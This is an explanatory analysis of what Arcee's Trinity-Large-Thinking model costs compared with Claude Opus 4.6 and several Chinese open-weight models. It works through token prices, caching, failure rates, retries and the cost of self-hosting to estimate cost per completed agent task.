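Arcee's price claim was accurate for output tokens. Trinity-Large-Thinking cost $0.90 per million and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25, making Trinity 96.4% cheaper. If both models use the same number of tokens on a task, the saving is about 95%. The saving shrinks when Trinity needs more tokens or fails more often. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the command-line test where Trinity did worst, a completed task probably cost about as much with Trinity as with Opus.

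### The list prices

Atkins gave only the output price in the launch post. Vals AI, which had tested the model through Arcee's own service by 4 April 2026, also lists an input price of $0.25 per million tokens. The reseller Vercel charged the same input and output prices. The Opus prices below come from Anthropic's *Pricing*.

| Price per million tokens | Trinity | Opus 4.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
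| Output | $0.90 | $25.00 | 28 |
| New input | $0.25 | $5.00 | 20 |
| Cached input | $0.06 | $0.50 | 8 |

Cached input is text the server recently processed and kept, so the provider can charge less to read it again. Trinity's cached price is OpenRouter's, as listed in CloudPrice's *Arcee Trinity Large Thinking*. In June, OpenRouter charged $0.22 for uncached input and $0.85 for output, according to the price tracker LLM Suite, and CloudPrice later recorded $0.25 and $0.80.

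Opus 4.6's basic price stayed the same, but long prompts became cheaper. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that at launch, Anthropic charged $10 for input and $37.50 for output when a single prompt exceeded 200,000 tokens. Anthropic has since dropped that surcharge.

### From tokens to tasks

An agent task with 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost $1.25 on Opus ($1.00 for input and $0.25 for output). The same number of tokens would cost about $0.06 on Trinity ($0.05 for input and $0.009 for output), so Opus would be about 21 times as expensive.

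Most of that input is the same conversation, resent on every pass. An agent that starts with *a* tokens and adds *b* on each pass reads this many tokens over *n* passes:

input = *na* + *bn*(*n* − 1)/2

If the input starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with each pass, the total is 200,000 input tokens over 16 passes and 656,000 over 32. A model that takes twice as many steps can therefore cost over three times as much. Longer reasoning traces have a similar effect, because the user pays for each trace once as output and again as input on every later pass. An agent task can take 20 to 100 turns, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of an industry talk.

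If Trinity uses three times as many tokens as Opus, the example task costs $0.18 with Trinity, which is still 86% cheaper, and the ratio of Opus's cost to Trinity's falls to 7. If Trinity uses seven times as many, as it did on Terminal-Bench, the task costs $0.41 and the ratio is 3.

Tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Anthropic model, cost 40% less than Opus 4.6's. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found that running its full set of tests cost only 16% less with Sonnet ($2,088 against $2,486), because Sonnet wrote 28% more output tokens. For this reason, SemiAnalysis argues in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* that buyers should compare cost per task rather than cost per token.

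### What caching changes

In the 16-pass example, only 20,000 of the 200,000 input tokens are new. The other 180,000 are text that the model has already read. Anthropic charges $6.25 per million to store new text for five minutes and $0.50 to read it back, so the task costs:

- $0.125 to store the new input
- $0.09 to reread the rest
- $0.25 for output

With caching, Opus's bill falls from $1.25 to about $0.47. Trinity's falls from $0.06 to about $0.024 at OpenRouter's prices, assuming no extra charge for storing text in the cache. Opus then costs about 20 times as much as Trinity, almost the same ratio as without caching, even though its price for cached text is only 8 times as high. The ratio barely changes because output now makes up more than half of Opus's bill, and Trinity's discount is largest on output.

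If only Opus has a working cache, the comparison changes to $0.06 for Trinity and $0.47 for Opus, or about 8 times as much. A developer moving an agent from Anthropic to a cheaper host should check how often the new host reads from its cache, as well as whether it lists a cached price.

### The cost of failed attempts

Failed attempts also cost money, so if a model completes a share *p* of its tasks at a cost of *c* per attempt, each completed task costs *c*/*p*. The table shows this cost for the example task, using the SWE-bench Verified success rates from Arcee AI's launch table (75.6% for Opus and 63.2% for Trinity).

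| Trinity's token use | Trinity, per attempt | Trinity, per completed task | Opus, per completed task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Opus | $0.06 | $0.09 | $1.65 | 18 |
| 3 times as many | $0.18 | $0.28 | $1.65 | 6 |
| 7 times as many | $0.41 | $0.65 | $1.65 | 2.5 |

Trinity remains cheaper in every row because the 20-fold gap in price far outweighs the 12-point gap in success rate. However, the example's token counts are invented, and Arcee has not published how many tokens Trinity used on SWE-bench.

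Cost per completed task also leaves out the damage that failures do. Suppose nobody checks the work, and each unnoticed failure costs *L* to put right later. Trinity saves $1.19 per attempt but fails 12.4 percentage points more often, so it is cheaper overall only if

*L* < $1.19 / 0.124 ≈ $9.60

A mislabeled email costs less than that, but a bug that reaches customers or an improper refund usually costs far more, which would make Opus the cheaper model despite its higher price.

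### When retries pay

If a check can reliably detect failures, Trinity can attempt every task first and Opus can take over the 36.8% that fail. The average model cost is then $0.06 + 0.368 × $1.25, or about $0.52 per task, compared with $1.25 for sending everything to Opus. This saves money as long as the check costs less than $0.73 per task. An automatic test costs almost nothing, but a person paid $60 an hour would have to finish each check in under 44 seconds.

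Letting Trinity retry its own failures is even cheaper, but less dependable because the attempts are not independent. A model that makes an error interpreting a piece of code will probably make it again, and on such tasks retries only add to the cost. If attempts were independent, at least one of two would succeed on 86.5% of tasks (1 − 0.368²), which is more than Opus solves in one attempt, at about a fifteenth of the price.

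This approach works best in programming, because a project's existing tests catch many bad repairs and the agent can discard its changes before trying again. But real work has no equivalent of SWE-bench's hidden tests. Retries work worst for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or cancelling the wrong booking.

Failed attempts also take time. Dividing Vals AI's time per attempt on Terminal-Bench by each model's success rate gives 94 minutes of running time per completed task for Trinity and 26 for Opus.

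### What the tests actually cost

According to the Chinese-language guide to PinchBench, the leaderboard can rank models by average token cost or by a value score that combines success, speed and cost. Arcee cited only the success ranking, so its claim combines a PinchBench score with a saving that nobody measured on PinchBench.

Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026) gives $2,486 as the cost of running its full index on Opus at maximum effort, before any discount for caching. The 58 million output tokens account for $1,450 of that, and the remaining $1,036 would pay for about 207 million input tokens. At Trinity's prices, the same tokens would have cost $104, or one twenty-fourth as much.

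Long office tasks cost more. Opus was the most expensive model Artificial Analysis (2026) had yet tested on GDPval-AA, using about 160 million tokens on 220 tasks, or about 730,000 per task. At the ordinary input price, that many tokens would cost about $3.60 per task. Caching would lower this estimate, and the higher price of output tokens would raise it.

MEO Advisors' private reasoning test is one of the few tests of Trinity with a published cost. The whole run cost $0.91, or about half a cent per question. Because the model got so few questions right, MEO Advisors put the cost per correct answer at 3.5 cents. This was not an agent test, but it shows how much failures can raise the cost of getting correct results from a low-priced model.

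The best agent comparison comes from Vals AI's token counts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (2.70 million per attempt for Trinity, 0.38 million for Opus). Vals AI doesn't separate input from output, but the possible range is narrow if both models had the same mix and no caching:

| Assumption | Trinity, per attempt | Opus, per attempt | Trinity, per completed task | Opus, per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
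| All tokens were input | $0.68 | $1.90 | $3.75 | $3.25 |
| All tokens were output | $2.43 | $9.50 | $13.52 | $16.26 |

The actual cost is probably near the first row, since agents use many more input tokens than output tokens. That would make Trinity about 15% more expensive per completed task. If nearly all the tokens were cached input, Trinity was almost three times as expensive, because the two models' prices for cached input are closer together.

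Trinity completed only 16 tasks, so a slightly luckier run could have made it the cheaper model in the first row. The harness can also change the cost a great deal, as Princeton's HAL leaderboard shows for Claude Opus 4.5, which has the same token prices as Opus 4.6. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, Opus 4.5 completed 77.78% of the tasks for $87.16 in Claude Code, according to *Claude Opus 4.5*. *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* records 42.22% for $168.99 in another harness. The scores fit a test of 45 tasks, so each completed task cost about $2.50 in Claude Code and $8.90 in the other harness.

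### Against the Chinese models

Arcee compared Trinity's price only with Opus's. A comparison with Chinese models is more useful to someone already willing to use an open-weight model. The table gives each Chinese model's break-even price, the price per token above which Trinity becomes the better buy, as a multiple of Trinity's price. The SWE-bench column assumes that all the models use the same number of tokens, while the Terminal-Bench column uses Vals AI's token counts.

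| Model | Break-even on SWE-bench Verified | Break-even on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1.15 times Trinity's price | 13.8 times |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.19 times | 6.6 times |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.12 times | 7.7 times |

On SWE-bench, Trinity is cheaper per repair than any rival whose tokens cost at least 20% more. On terminal tasks, MiniMax-M2.7 would be cheaper than Trinity if its tokens cost less than about $1.65 for input and $5.95 for output. Arcee AI's *Pricing* listed GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, at $1.40 and $4.40 in November 2026. At those prices, GLM-5 would have been far cheaper than Trinity for terminal work but several times more expensive for code repairs.

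So the cost case for choosing Trinity over the Chinese models is weaker than the case for choosing it over Opus, and depends much more on the task. It is strongest for short tasks that Trinity can usually complete without many extra steps.

### Later prices

The same Arcee price list no longer included any Trinity model in November. It offered models from Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, all Chinese companies. In its *Deprecation Policy*, Arcee AI promises 30 days' notice before retiring a widely used hosted model, but typically no more than five business days for others. The weights stay available to download.

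Cheaper competitors had also appeared. In August, Willison (2026) pointed to DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, an open-weight model at $0.14 for input and $0.27 for output. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, less than Trinity cost at launch.

For identical text, Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 4% more than Opus 4.6, even though its token prices, $4 and $20, are 20% lower. This is because Anthropic changed how its models divide text into tokens from version 4.7 onwards, and the same text now produces about 30% more of them. Opus 5.5 is therefore cheaper only if it does the work in fewer tokens. On its *Claude Opus 4.8* page, Anthropic estimates that typical work costs 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, partly because it uses fewer tokens.

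### Running the model oneself

A company that downloads Trinity pays for hardware instead of tokens. vLLM's default configuration uses eight Nvidia H200 processors and stores each parameter in two bytes, so the weights take up about 796 gigabytes. Together, the eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, and the remainder holds the conversations in progress. Dell lists its XE9680 server with H200s as compatible, and the cloud company Vultr describes a larger setup with 1,440 gigabytes.

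If such a server rents for $20 an hour, the same money would buy about 340 of the 200,000-token example tasks at Arcee's launch prices. Self-hosting therefore saves money only if the server completes more than 340 tasks every hour, day and night. It would have to read about 19,000 tokens per second while writing about 940. Few companies have that much steady work for one model. Compared with uncached Opus, the server breaks even at 16 tasks an hour, provided that Trinity can do them.

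Paying staff to run the server would raise both thresholds, so for many companies control over the model would be a better reason to host Trinity than saving money.
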